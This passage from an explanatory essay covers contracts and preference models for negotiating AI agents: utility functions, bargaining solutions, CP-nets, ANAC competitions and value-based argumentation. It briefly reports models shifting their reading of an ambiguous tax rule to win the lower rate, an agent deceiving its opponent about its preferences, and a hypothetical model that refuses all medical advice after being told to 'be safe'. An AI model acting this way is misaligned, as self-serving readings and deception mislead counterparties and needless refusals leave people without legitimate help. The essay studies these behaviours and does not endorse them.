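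Formal terms have loopholes too. A careless drafter who translated "some rings" as "rings ≥ 1" would have written the loophole into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a repair shop that rewarded its mechanics for completed repairs. That term was easy to measure, but it was the wrong one because it gave mechanics a reason to tell customers that sound cars needed work. A formal contract also doesn't stop a gullible agent from signing a bad deal, since a bad deal can be well formed.

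### Speed and numbers

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes agents as temporary programs that run at machine speed. They may also become very common. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, a standard Google introduced for messages between agents. If agents on one marketplace made a million deals a day and one in a thousand led to a dispute, people would have to settle a thousand disputes a day, many of them over less money than an hour of a lawyer's time costs.

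This rules out human judges for small deals, but the deals could still be written in prose. In one arrangement that Wyse and colleagues tested, two agents playing a board game made a deal in ordinary language, and a third language model read the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the deal covered the proposed move. Such a judge is fast and cheap. But it reads text that the parties wrote, so an opponent who can manipulate the buyer's agent might manipulate the judge too.

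### What a third party can enforce

An outside authority has to know what the parties agreed to before it can enforce their agreement. Wyse and colleagues present contracts as one solution, since a contract is a record that all the agents can see and approve. This is a good argument for writing the terms down, but a weaker one for making them formal, because courts enforce prose contracts every day and supply missing terms when they have to.

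Contracts between agents do need formal terms when a simple program enforces them. Code that holds a caterer's deposit can return it when a field changes to "delivered", but it cannot decide whether the caterer used its best efforts. For that it needs a ruling from a person or a language model, and the parties have to agree in advance whose ruling counts.

### The price of being explicit

Even if agents can write exact terms, their principals may not want them to, because asking for a clause can reveal private information, as with the caterer's oven. *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (Spier, 1992) proved that if contracts are costly to draft or enforce, private information makes them less complete than they would be if both sides knew everything. Agents may make drafting almost free, but the result would still hold as long as enforcement stayed expensive.

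Extra terms can also make later renegotiation harder. *More Is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2024) argues that a clause about one event becomes a reference point when the parties have to renegotiate after a different one. Suppose a contract gives the caterer an extra 150 dollars if the lift is broken. The lift works, but the company moves the event to a public holiday, a change the contract doesn't cover. The caterer may treat 150 dollars as the going rate for any inconvenience, while the manager thinks the lift clause is irrelevant. The paper shows that if the parties already have the same idea of a reasonable split, they do strictly better to leave the clause out. It isn't clear that software would form such expectations, but the people it represents might.

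Some deals also depend on the parties leaving things unstated. An agent that insisted that Ukraine acknowledge an agreement with Russia might have prevented the Black Sea grain deal.

### Intended and unnoticed ambiguity

Whether clarification helps depends on how the ambiguity arose. Suppose the caterer promises the discount "if the food is late and cold or incomplete". The food arrives hot and on time, but ten meals are missing. The manager reads the clause as "(late and cold) or incomplete" and claims her 10%. The caterer reads it as "late and (cold or incomplete)" and refuses. If neither side noticed the ambiguity when they signed, both would probably have been glad to fix it. A formal language would have made them do so, because it has fixed rules for grouping "and" and "or".

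Sometimes one side notices and keeps quiet. Choi and colleagues gave models a tax rule with this structure and two possible rates, then swapped the rates. A model that stuck to one reading would have got the lower rate half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B were among the models that tended to change their reading to get the lower rate. The case for explicit terms is very strong here because one side gains from the other's mistake.

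In constructive ambiguity, both sides know that the words have two readings and sign for that reason. A formal language can't express such a clause if it gives each expression exactly one meaning, but it can leave a question open. Sajja and colleagues treat a contract as a restriction on how the parties may act, so an incomplete contract may permit several courses of action. It may also permit none, as when a caterer has promised hot food and the power fails. A formal language could also record that the parties disagree by attributing a separate statement to each of them, much as the Shanghai Communiqué did in prose.

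Parties to a contract may have good reason to leave gaps in it. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, found that when a court can't verify some parts of a party's performance, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even if the court could verify them. An agent that finds a gap in a draft should therefore ask its principal before filling it.

### Three separate claims

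People who say that agents need explicit terms may mean that the final agreement should be formal, that agents should disclose their principals' preferences to each other, or that each agent needs a formal representation of those preferences for its own use. A person can accept any of these claims without the others. For example, the manager's agent could work from a page of prose, keep her limits secret, and still sign a formal contract for 100 meals at 10 dollars.

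The argument is strongest for a formal agreement. Agents may not be able to rely on shared background, reputation or human judges, and each of these doubts is a reason to use terms that an enforcer can identify. Clear prose will often be enough, unless a program has to check or enforce the terms.

If two agents share little background, neither can easily guess what the other wants, so disclosing some of their preferences helps them find a good deal. But in an example from Wyse and colleagues, a trader who would gladly give ten oranges for an apple has good reason to hide this and hope to give only five. Pact offers a compromise, in which a buyer declares that it cares about a book's quality but not how much. A buyer that declared no interest in the book would invite deals in which it pays and gets nothing. Gopinathan and colleagues don't ask for the full utility function because they say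 no reasonable agent would report it honestly.

The main arguments for giving an agent formal preferences are that they protect it from manipulation and let it make deals faster. If a separate program compares every offer with a stored limit of 10 dollars, the caterer's agent can't talk that limit up to 12, and the manager needn't approve each deal herself. Formal rules for the negotiation can't replace formal preferences. In an experiment in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two language models took part in auctions where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Each model's prompt stated that value. One model bid it in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but bid it exactly only once. An agent that computed its bids from a correct utility function would have bid the right amount every time.

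## Preferences as utility functions and rankings

An agent can always turn a utility function into a ranking by sorting the deals by score, but it can't recover the scores from a ranking alone, because many different functions give the same order. Most researchers who build negotiating agents have used utility functions. Others think people can rarely say how much better one deal is than another, and that agents should manage without this information.

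### Adding up the issues

The most common utility function scores each issue separately and adds up the results:

u(deal) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Here sⱼ is a score from 0 to 1 for the option chosen on issue j, and wⱼ is the weight of that issue. The weights sum to 1. Researchers call this a linear additive utility function.

Suppose the office manager now has a larger budget and would pay 12 dollars a meal rather than serve sandwiches. Her scores fall evenly from 1 for her best option to 0 for her worst, so 8 dollars scores 1, 10 dollars scores 0.5 and 12 dollars scores 0. Delivery in weeks 1, 2 and 3 scores 1, 0.5 and 0, and the discount scores 1 if she gets it and 0 if she doesn't. Her weights are 0.3 for price, 0.5 for delivery and 0.2 for the discount. The caterer has the opposite preferences on every issue and cares most about price, with weights of 0.6 for price, 0.2 for delivery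 and 0.2 for the discount.

An obvious compromise is to meet in the middle, at 10 dollars in week 2. The parties can't halve the discount, so suppose the caterer gets its way and there is none. The scores are:

manager: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

caterer: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

If the caterer instead delivers in week 1 and charges 12 dollars, still without a discount, the manager gets 0.5 and the caterer 0.8. Both gain, although they disagree on every issue, because the manager cares more about delivery and the caterer more about price. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) explains that such trade-offs are possible when agents value different issues differently. Agents that negotiated each issue separately might well have compromised halfway on both and missed the better deal.

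### The Nash bargaining solution

Six of the 18 deals are Pareto-efficient. Each of the other twelve is worse for both sides than one of these six.

| Deal | Manager | Caterer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dollars, week 1, discount | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 10 dollars, week 1, discount | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| 12 dollars, week 1, discount | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.420 |
| 12 dollars, week 1, no discount | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
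| 12 dollars, week 2, no discount | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| 12 dollars, week 3, no discount | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

Moving down the table helps the caterer and hurts the manager, so efficiency alone can't settle which of the six they should choose. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal:

(u₁ − r₁) × (u₂ − r₂)

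where r₁ and r₂ are the reservation values. If both are 0, the Nash solution is 12 dollars in week 1 with the discount, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 is the highest product. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the rule avoids very one-sided deals. It also rewards a party with a good alternative. If the manager had a fallback worth 0.6 to her, that deal would give a product of only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The deal at 10 dollars would give 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, so the solution would move to the lower price.

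The units used for each side's utilities don't affect which outcome has the highest Nash product. Vente and colleagues point out that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten would leave its decisions unchanged but make it appear to perform much better. If one side's utilities and reservation value are multiplied by ten, every Nash product is also multiplied by ten, so the same outcome still ranks first. Adding the two parties' utilities would instead give that side ten times as much influence.

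Vente and colleagues also describe the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an efficient deal that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. The manager and the caterer could each get at most 1, so this solution would give them equal scores. None of the six deals does, but the Nash solution, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, comes closest. The two rules can lead to different deals. Removing a deal other than the Nash solution never changes the Nash solution, but if that deal was one side's favourite, removing it can change the proportions required by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

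A negotiating agent usually can't compute either solution, because it knows only its own side's utilities. Researchers mostly use them after a negotiation to judge how fair the deal was. A mediator that both sides trusted with their utility functions could also use either solution to propose a deal.

### Issues that depend on each other

The manager's additive function adds 0.2 for the discount in every week. But if the company event is at the end of week 3, she may accept that week only with the discount, whatever the price, because she wants the caterer to have something to lose. The function gives 0.3 to 8 dollars in week 3 without the discount and 0.2 to 12 dollars in week 3 with it. Any reservation value low enough for her agent to accept the second deal, which she wants, would also let it accept the first, which she refuses.

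Different weights would not help. In week 1 she would still rather pay 8 dollars without the discount than 12 dollars with it, so the price difference has to count for more than the discount, but in week 3 it has to count for less. An additive function can't do both because it has only one weight for each issue.

Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, describe a more general kind of function, which adds terms for combinations of issues. If each issue xᵢ is either 0 or 1, the function is:

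U = Σ αᵢxᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ αᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The second sum covers pairs of issues and the third covers groups of three. The term αᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ contributes to the total only if both issues equal 1. A positive α means two things are worth more together than separately, like a printer and its ink, and a negative α means one partly replaces the other. If the largest groups contain k issues, the function is k-additive.

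The manager needs only one such term. Her agent can subtract 0.4 from the utility of any deal that combines week 3 with no discount. This lowers the utility of 8 dollars in week 3 without the discount from 0.3 to −0.1, below her reservation value of 0. The utility of 12 dollars in week 3 with the discount stays at 0.2.

A designer can write the same exception as a constraint. TU Delft's documentation for GENIUS, an older program for testing negotiators, describes "hyper-rectangles", which are boxes in the deal space that set bounds on some of the issues. A deal gets a box's utility if it satisfies all the bounds, and nothing from that box otherwise. The manager's box would have the bounds "week 3" and "no discount" and a utility of −0.4. In NegMAS, a newer program, a designer can give each box its own function instead of a fixed number, according to NegMAS's *HyperRectangleUtilityFunction*.

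Constraints are convenient for writing down exceptions, but many overlapping constraints can make good deals hard to find. An agent that improves its offer by changing one issue at a time may reach a deal that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. Researchers have therefore used general search methods such as simulated annealing, in which a program sometimes accepts a worse deal so that it can go on to find a better one.

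### What interactions cost to compute

With an additive function, an agent finds its favourite deal by picking the best option on each issue. If the issues interact, it may have to check every deal. A hundred yes-or-no issues have 4,950 pairs of issues and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible deals. In the 2014 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, the test problems had non-linear utilities and between 10 and 50 issues, each with ten options. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) used the smallest version, which had 10¹⁰ possible deals. Checking them all at a million a second would take almost three hours.

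Robu and Klein reduce the number of checks with a utility graph, which has a point for each issue and a line between any two issues that interact. (If three or more issues interact, one link joins all of them, and the result is a hypergraph.) In the manager's graph, a line joins delivery and discount, and price stands alone, so her agent can choose the price separately. It checks three prices and six combinations of delivery and discount, for a total of nine checks instead of 18.

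Most graphs don't separate easily, but an agent can often cut them into parts. In one of Robu and Klein's examples, one of eight yes-or-no issues connects a group of four to a group of three. The agent sets the connecting issue to "no" and finds the best combination within each group. It then does the same with the issue set to "yes" and keeps the better of the two results. This takes 2 × (2⁴ + 2³) = 48 evaluations instead of 2⁸ = 256. For 100 issues that split into five groups of 20 with six connecting issues, the number falls from 1.27 × 10³⁰ to about 340 million.

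The saving depends on the shape of the graph. On problems with 50 issues and 50 lines, Robu and Klein's method needed about 61,000 evaluations when a few issues had most of the lines, and about 807,000 when the lines were placed at random. It would save little if nearly every issue interacted with every other. Robu and Klein think real preferences are very unlikely to be like that, which is plausible, but they tested the method only on computer-generated graphs. Someone also has to find out which issues interact and how strongly. Software can evaluate 61,000 deals quickly once it has the function, but that is too many questions to ask a manager.

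Even after the best deal has been computed, reaching it may be difficult. Dunne (2011), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, considers agents that own several goods and transfer one at a time, accepting a transfer only if it creates an overall gain that payments could divide among them. He constructs cases in which the number of transfers needed to reach a given allocation grows exponentially with the number of goods, even though extra goods never lower any agent's utility. These are worst cases, and ordinary trading may be much faster, but they show that complete utility functions don't guarantee a short negotiation.

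### Bargaining from a ranking

In *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018) argue that numerical utilities are hard for people to supply, and they study a protocol that doesn't require them. Two agents take turns offering a deal, and neither may repeat an offer that either has already made. If they refuse every offer, the last remaining deal becomes the agreement. The paper assumes that both agents prefer any deal to none.

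The manager ranks the six efficient catering deals from the top of the table down, and the caterer ranks them from the bottom up. If the manager's agent makes the first offer, the caterer's agent can refuse three offers and the manager's agent can refuse two. The caterer can therefore rule out the top three rows and the manager the bottom two, which leaves only 12 dollars in week 1 without the discount. If the caterer's agent goes first, the manager gets the extra refusal and the result is 12 dollars in week 1 with the discount, so each side does better when the other makes the first offer.

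Erlich and colleagues work out what each agent should offer if both know the two rankings. If some deal is in the lower part of both rankings, the agent should offer that. Otherwise it should offer whatever its opponent likes least. The manager's agent would open with 8 dollars in week 1 and the discount, then go up to 10 dollars and then to 12, and the caterer's agent would refuse each time. This would look like ordinary haggling, although neither agent has a utility function.

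They also prove that the result is always in the set chosen by an existing rule, Rational Compromise. Under this rule, the parties go down their rankings together until at least one deal has appeared on both. In the catering case, the two sides' top three deals don't overlap. Their top four share two deals, which are 12 dollars in week 1 with and without the discount. These also have the two highest Nash products, 0.42 and 0.40. The rankings therefore narrow the 18 deals to the best two, but the choice between them depends on who spoke first.

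Agents rarely know each other's rankings. An agent that knows nothing about its opponent can still use its refusals on the deals it likes least. With 18 deals, the agent that goes first can be sure of avoiding its bottom eight. But if only one agent knows both rankings, it can use that knowledge to get a better deal.

Tournament results for MiCRO, a strategy that works down a sorted list of deals, suggest that numerical utilities were of little help in conceding well on the test problems. MiCRO finished only ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition, though it came second the next year. According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, however, a later analysis found that it was the best entrant in game-theoretic terms, meaning roughly that if every agent used it, none would gain by switching to another entrant's strategy. Their multiparty version also outperformed the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018.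 But MiCRO has to sort every deal before it begins, which would be impractical with 10¹⁰ deals.

### Conditional preference networks

A principal can state her preferences one issue at a time instead of ranking every deal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) presents conditional preference networks for this purpose. Each statement compares the options on one issue, "all else being equal", and may depend on the options chosen for other issues. In the network, each issue is a point, and an arrow from one issue to another means that the choice on the first affects her preferences on the second.

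The manager's rule about week 3 would not produce an arrow. She wants the discount in every week, and only the strength of that wish changes, which a CP-net does not record. Suppose instead that the timing she prefers depends on the discount. If the caterer will pay for lateness, she would like the food as close to the event as possible. If it won't, she would like it early, to be safe. Her CP-net then looks like this:

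Discount → Delivery  Price

| Issue | Her preference, all else being equal |
|---|---|
| Price | 8 dollars over 10, and 10 over 12 |
| Discount | yes over no |
| Delivery, with the discount | week 3 over week 2, and week 2 over week 1 |
| Delivery, without the discount | week 1 over week 2, and week 2 over week 3 |

The agent finds her favourite deal by following the arrow, choosing the discount first and then week 3. It chooses the price of 8 dollars separately. If the arrows don't form a loop, this takes time proportional to the size of the network, according to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009).

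Comparing two given deals is harder. The agent has to find a chain of changes from one to the other, each of which makes a single issue worse according to the manager's statements. For example, her statements imply that she prefers 10 dollars in week 2 with the discount to 10 dollars in week 1 without it, because moving from week 2 to week 1 makes the deal worse while she has the discount, and losing the discount then makes it worse again. In general this problem is NP-hard even when the network has no loops, so no known method is fast on every large network.

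No such chain exists for 45 of the 153 possible pairs of deals, so the manager's four lines leave those comparisons undecided. In each of these pairs, one deal has a lower price and the other has delivery or discount terms she likes better. She has not said, for instance, whether she prefers 12 dollars in week 3 with the discount to 8 dollars in week 3 without it. *CP-nets and Nash equilibria* makes the same point with restaurant meals, where a preference about what to have with a particular main course doesn't rank two meals with different main courses.

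A CP-net gives most of a ranking with little effort, but it leaves out some comparisons, including the kind of swap that made both sides better off in the additive example. When a comparison is missing, the agent can't tell whether the manager has a preference that she didn't mention or can't compare the two deals. It can ask her or refuse the swap. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* gives an example in which the negotiation leaves more than one possible agreement and the protocol picks one at random.

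### The negotiating-agents competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, held every year since 2010, has mostly tested how well agents bargain rather than how well they learn what somebody wants, because the organisers usually give each agent its utility function. In 2022, for example, they used a linear additive function, according to *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes one of that year's entries. The competition's current software, NegMAS, is more flexible. It has separate types for partly ordered preferences, rankings, numerical utilities and utilities that the agent knows only as probabilities.

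Recent editions of ANAC have used more complicated preferences. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag et al., 2026) describes a main league in which one agent negotiated with several opponents in turn, and its score depended on the combination of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter bargained with several employers over salary and office days. His utility was additive within each negotiation but not across them, because only his best offer counted. In another, a buyer wanted ten units of a product across all deals and lost utility for buying more or fewer.

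The number of possible combinations of deals grows quickly in such a contest. If the office manager approached five caterers in turn and could make any of 18 deals, or none, with each, there would be 19⁵ combinations, or nearly 2.5 million. Aydoğan and colleagues call this "memory explosion" the biggest challenge of the league. An agent called RUFL searched a tree of possible future deals to a limited depth. SAC Agent acted as if no further deals would follow, and used machine learning to control how fast it conceded. The two agents tied for first place among 12 finalists with a score of 0.399. Aydoğan and colleagues think that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance, but SAC Agent and the third-placed agent both did so. In these scenarios, at least, a crude approximation of the full utility function could compete with a more careful one.

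The 2026 league rewarded agents for hiding their preferences. Its rules, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), give each agent its own utility function and reservation value but not its opponent's. Each agent estimates the other's function during the talks. The score of agent A is:

(u(deal) − r) / (max u − r) + τ_A / (τ_A + τ_B)

The first part measures how much A gained from the deal, as a share of the most it could have gained. In the second part, τ_A measures how well A estimated B's preferences, and τ_B how well B estimated A's. Both come from Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order.

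Suppose the catering agents agree on 12 dollars in week 1 with the discount, which gives the manager's agent 0.7 and the caterer's agent 0.6. The manager's agent ordered 75% of the caterer's pairs correctly, while the caterer's agent ordered 50% of the manager's correctly, no better than guessing. The manager's agent therefore gets 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.6 of the extra point and finishes with 1.3, and the caterer's agent finishes with 1.0. If an agent got the order of its opponent's deals exactly right but all the magnitudes wrong, its estimate would still count as perfect.

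Deception can also get the deceiver a better deal. If the manager's agent convinced the caterer's agent that the manager cared most about price, agreeing to 12 dollars would look like a large sacrifice. The manager's agent could then ask for week 1 and the discount in return. This tactic works only because the caterer's agent is looking for a deal that suits both sides, so it leaves an opponent worse off for being constructive. The season ended in August 2026, and ANAC (2026) plans to run the league again in 2027. It will also add a league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party.

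### When the agent is unsure

A principal is likely to compare only a few deals, so the agent has to estimate the principal's preferences over the rest. In *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020), the user ranks some example deals, and the agent, ANESIA, searches for the utility function that agrees best with that partial ranking. The search method, inspired by fireflies, moves a group of candidate functions towards the better ones. ANESIA then uses the estimated function to decide the lowest utility it will offer or accept.

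Several utility functions usually fit what the user said. Suppose the manager says only that she prefers 12 dollars in week 1 with the discount to 8 dollars in week 2 without it. The original weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 are consistent with this, and so are three equal weights, but the two sets rank some other offers differently. With the original weights, 10 dollars in week 1 without the discount scores 0.65, and 10 dollars in week 2 with it scores 0.60. With equal weights, the scores are 0.50 and 0.67, so the second offer ranks higher.

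If the agent thought the two sets of weights were equally likely, it could average each deal's scores. That gives 0.58 for week 1 and 0.63 for week 2, so it would choose week 2 with the discount. A better plan is to ask the manager which of the two deals she prefers, because her answer would rule out one set of weights. Choosing between two deals is also easier for her than stating a weight. But the agent should save such questions for deals that the caterer might accept.

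### Are the numbers worth having?

Numerical utilities are most clearly justified in decisions under risk. Suppose the caterer offers 10 dollars in week 2 with the discount, which is worth 0.6 to the manager. Her agent could hold out for week 1, worth 0.85, but the caterer might walk away and leave her with 0. Holding out is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than 0.6 / 0.85, or about 71%. A ranking places week 1 above the current offer and no deal below it, but the agent can't calculate this threshold from the ranking alone.

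For this calculation to make sense, the numbers have to reflect how the manager feels about risk. One way to get them is to ask her to compare offers with lotteries, though few people will be confident in their answers. If she is indifferent between the caterer's offer and a lottery with a 60% chance of her best deal and a 40% chance of her worst, then the offer has a utility of 0.6 on a scale where her worst deal is 0 and her best is 1.

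An agent also needs numerical utilities to account for delay. Vente and colleagues describe a common model in which the agent multiplies a deal's utility by δᵗ, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline and δ is at most 1. If δ = 0.8, a deal worth 0.7 at the deadline is worth 0.56 now, so the manager's agent should accept an immediate deal worth 0.6 instead.

Negotiators can find efficient deals without numerical utilities. An agent needs only a ranking to recognise that it prefers 12 dollars in week 1 to 10 dollars in week 2, and if the other side also prefers the first deal, it is an improvement for both. Robu and Klein show that a mediator can find all the efficient deals by asking each party only which of two deals it prefers. In their tests, this took 4 to 5.5 times as many questions as asking for utilities, but each question is easier to answer, so the extra questions may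 be acceptable for a human principal. However, a mediator can't compute the Nash solution from rankings.

The strongest objection to using numbers is that people will supply them whether or not they mean anything. The manager's weights look doubtful. She gives 0.3 to cutting the price from 12 dollars to 8, which saves her 400 dollars on 100 meals. She gives 0.2 to the discount, which on the same scale is worth about 267 dollars. But 10% off a bill of 1,200 dollars is 120 dollars, and she gets that only if the food is late. She may value the discount because it encourages the caterer to be on time, or she may have picked 0.2 because it sounded about right.

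Small errors of this kind can change the outcome. The manager gives two deals a score of 0.5, one of which is 12 dollars in week 1 without the discount. If she had scored both at 0.54, a difference probably too small for anyone to judge reliably, her ranking of the 18 deals would have stayed the same. But the Nash product of that 12-dollar deal would have risen from 0.40 to 0.432, and she would have lost the discount.

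An agent can also use numbers only to rank deals. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* splits a utility function over groups of issues that may overlap, and treats the function only as a compact way to store a ranking. It notes that in many applications only the order matters. An agent that used its scores this way could still sort deals, work down the list and recognise swaps that help its principal, but it would not rely on the size of the gap between scores of 0.50 and 0.54.

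For an order like the manager's, the best compromise seems to be for her agent to start with a few comparisons, store a function that fits them, and check any decision that depends on the exact numbers by trying other functions that fit equally well. If they all lead to the same decision, the exact numbers don't matter. Otherwise the agent should ask her, since neither a utility function nor a ranking contains the reasons from which it might work out the answer. Numbers deserve more trust when they come from something measurable, such as a factory's profit. Each agent in the competition's supply chain league has to maximise that profit, according to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*.

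## Values as reasons behind preferences

An agent that sees only the manager's offers can learn that she prefers week 1 to week 2, but not why. Some researchers think negotiating agents should represent the reasons for preferences and sometimes exchange them, because a reason can help an agent judge an offer that nobody ranked in advance. Sceptics reply that a richer utility function could hold the same information, that negotiators will lie about their reasons, and that nobody can design a format for values without first deciding what values are.

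### A deal outside the original 18

Suppose the caterer's only van is away all of week 1, so the caterer's agent refuses every deal with delivery in that week. The manager's agent refuses every deal with delivery in week 2 or 3. Together they rule out all 18 deals, and the talks would fail if the agents could exchange only offers.

But suppose the caterer's agent can ask why the manager insists on week 1. The manager's agent answers that the company event is on the Thursday of that week and that nobody can move it. The manager needs 100 hot meals in the office at noon and doesn't mind who drives them there. The kitchen is two streets away, so the caterer's agent proposes that two of the manager's staff collect the food, at 10 dollars a meal. No search of the original deal space could have found this deal, because every deal in it included delivery by the caterer. The agents have in effect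 added an issue, delivery or collection, which doubles the number of possible deals to 36.

In interest-based negotiation, agents discuss the goals behind their demands as well as the demands themselves. Roger Fisher and William Ury recommended it to human negotiators, and Rahwan (2004) adapted it for software in *Interest-based Negotiation in Multi-Agent Systems*. He pointed out that an agent's preferences may rest on false beliefs. In his example, an agent arranging a trip from Melbourne to Sydney wrongly believes that flying costs more than driving, so it may bargain hard for a hire car that its user would be better off without.

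Interest-based negotiation is one form of argumentation-based negotiation. *Argumentation-based negotiation*, a survey by Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), describes several ways agents can use reasons when they negotiate. An agent can explain what is wrong with an offer. If a union rejects a pension plan because it wants shorter hours, saying so saves the employer from drafting more pension plans. An agent can also justify its own demand, as when an employee lists the year's achievements to support a pay rise, or introduce a new issue, as when her manager offers shorter hours instead. The survey also counts threats and promises of reward as arguments, but a threat to fire somebody doesn't show what either side needs.

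### What exchanging goals achieved in simulation

By 2010 interest-based negotiation had many supporters and almost no empirical tests. Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010), in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, illustrate the idea with a customer who wants to hire a car for four days. The seller asks 400 dollars and the customer offers 200. The seller asks what the car is for instead of conceding, learns that the customer has a conference in Sydney, and sells a plane ticket for 250 dollars. The seller gives up nothing if it makes 100 dollars of profit on either sale.

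In a simulation, agents had several possible plans for reaching a goal and needed things that the other agent owned. Each agent could misjudge the value of the other's goods by up to 70% in either direction. Some pairs only bargained, while others could also ask what a request was for and suggest a cheaper plan. When one agent was buying and both underestimated the other's goods, there were 13.4% of cases in which the buyer reached its goal only if the agents could ask these questions. Averaged over all the errors tested, the figure was 2.2%. The questions made no difference when the buyer overestimated the seller's goods, because its first offer was high enough for the seller to accept at once.

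Advice could also hurt the agent that gave it. In one setting, both agents had goals but only one could ask questions and suggest plans. When this adviser overestimated the other agent's goods and the other agent underestimated the adviser's, the adviser reached its own goal 1.8 percentage points less often than with bargaining alone. After successful advice, the other agent reconsidered all its plans, but the adviser dropped a plan after every failed round and could run out of them. Pasquier and colleagues attribute this to a rule they had designed for agents with equal powers. When both agents could ask questions, they did better overall than with bargaining alone, though they sent more messages.

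These results support exchanging goals when the parties have misjudged costs and one of them can correct the other. They don't show how often real buyers and sellers are in that position.

### Arguments and their audiences

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about a deal because they rank their values differently. Trevor Bench-Capon gave a formal account of this in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). He started from an earlier theory by Phan Minh Dung, which ignores what arguments say and records only which argument attacks which. Bench-Capon's framework has five parts:

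- a set of arguments
- a list of which arguments attack which others
- a set of values
- a function, val, that gives the value each argument promotes
- a set of audiences, each with its own ordering of the values

An attack succeeds only if the audience doesn't care more about the value under attack:

A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A).

The audience accepts a set of arguments in which no member defeats another and which defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members. The set must also be impossible to enlarge without breaking these conditions. If the attacks form no loops, the audience can find the set by accepting every argument that nothing defeats, rejecting whatever those arguments defeat, and repeating with the arguments that remain.

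Suppose the caterer asks for 12 dollars a meal, and the manager discusses it with her finance director.

| Argument | Value promoted | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Pay 12 dollars, because a small local firm should get a fair price. | Fairness | – |
| B: Another caterer charges 10 dollars, so paying 12 would waste 200 dollars. | Thrift | A |
| C: The other caterer's portions are small, and the staff would go hungry. | Care for staff | B |

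The manager ranks care for staff first, then thrift, then fairness. Nothing attacks C, so she accepts it. C defeats B because she ranks care above thrift. Once B is defeated, nothing defeats A, so she accepts A too and pays the 12 dollars.

The finance director ranks thrift first, then care for staff, then fairness. He also accepts C, since he doesn't deny that the portions are small. But he ranks thrift above care, so C doesn't defeat B, and B defeats A. He therefore accepts B as well and refuses to pay.

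An audience rejects A only if it puts thrift first, as two of the six possible orderings of the three values do. An agent acting for either person could therefore settle this case by asking whether that person puts thrift first. The caterer's agent can also use the framework to choose its arguments. More talk of hungry staff won't persuade the finance director, but the agent could point out that after such small portions the company would have to buy extra food at 3 dollars a head, bringing the cheaper caterer's cost to 13 dollars. This argument promotes thrift, as B does, so its attack on B succeeds and he accepts A.

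He must believe the figure of 3 dollars. Bench-Capon handles matters of fact by treating truth as a value that every reasonable audience ranks first. The framework also records the order of the values but not how much is at stake, which is a more serious limitation for bargaining. The manager must let C defeat B even if the staff would miss only one biscuit each and the saving were 2,000 dollars. An additive utility function could weigh the lost biscuits against the saving.

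### The case for thick models of value

A more recent and more ambitious proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), aims to make AI systems, and the institutions that use them, serve what people value. It argues that the usual ways of representing values lose too much information.

Edelman and colleagues criticize the preference ordering, among other representations of values. A person who puts career before relationships has the same ordering whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family. Economists have tried to remove preferences that come from addiction or ignorance, but Edelman and colleagues point out that somebody first has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and the ordering doesn't help with that. It also cannot represent the structure of a person's reasons, for example that she values honesty because it enables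 trust. When two groups disagree about free speech, their orderings show opposite rankings but omit the arguments either group might use to persuade the other.

They also criticize values written as plain text, such as a prompt, a company's mission statement, or the "constitution" of principles that a developer gives a language model. Text can express reasons, but they object that it doesn't specify what its words mean or how one principle bears on another. Suppose a model told to "be helpful to users" is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, but refusing would help the student learn. The model has to interpret "helpful" anew each time, and may do so inconsistently. If the developer then adds "but be safe", the model might start refusing all medical advice. The manager's "look after the staff" has the same weakness, since it could mean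 larger portions or an earlier lunch.

An obvious remedy is for the model to ask. They reply that a model with no account of what a value is can't tell when it has understood one adequately. Values written as text can also include political slogans, and suggestions from the model that the user merely went along with. They raise reasonable worries, but their exam case is hypothetical, and they don't measure how inconsistently current models interpret such instructions.

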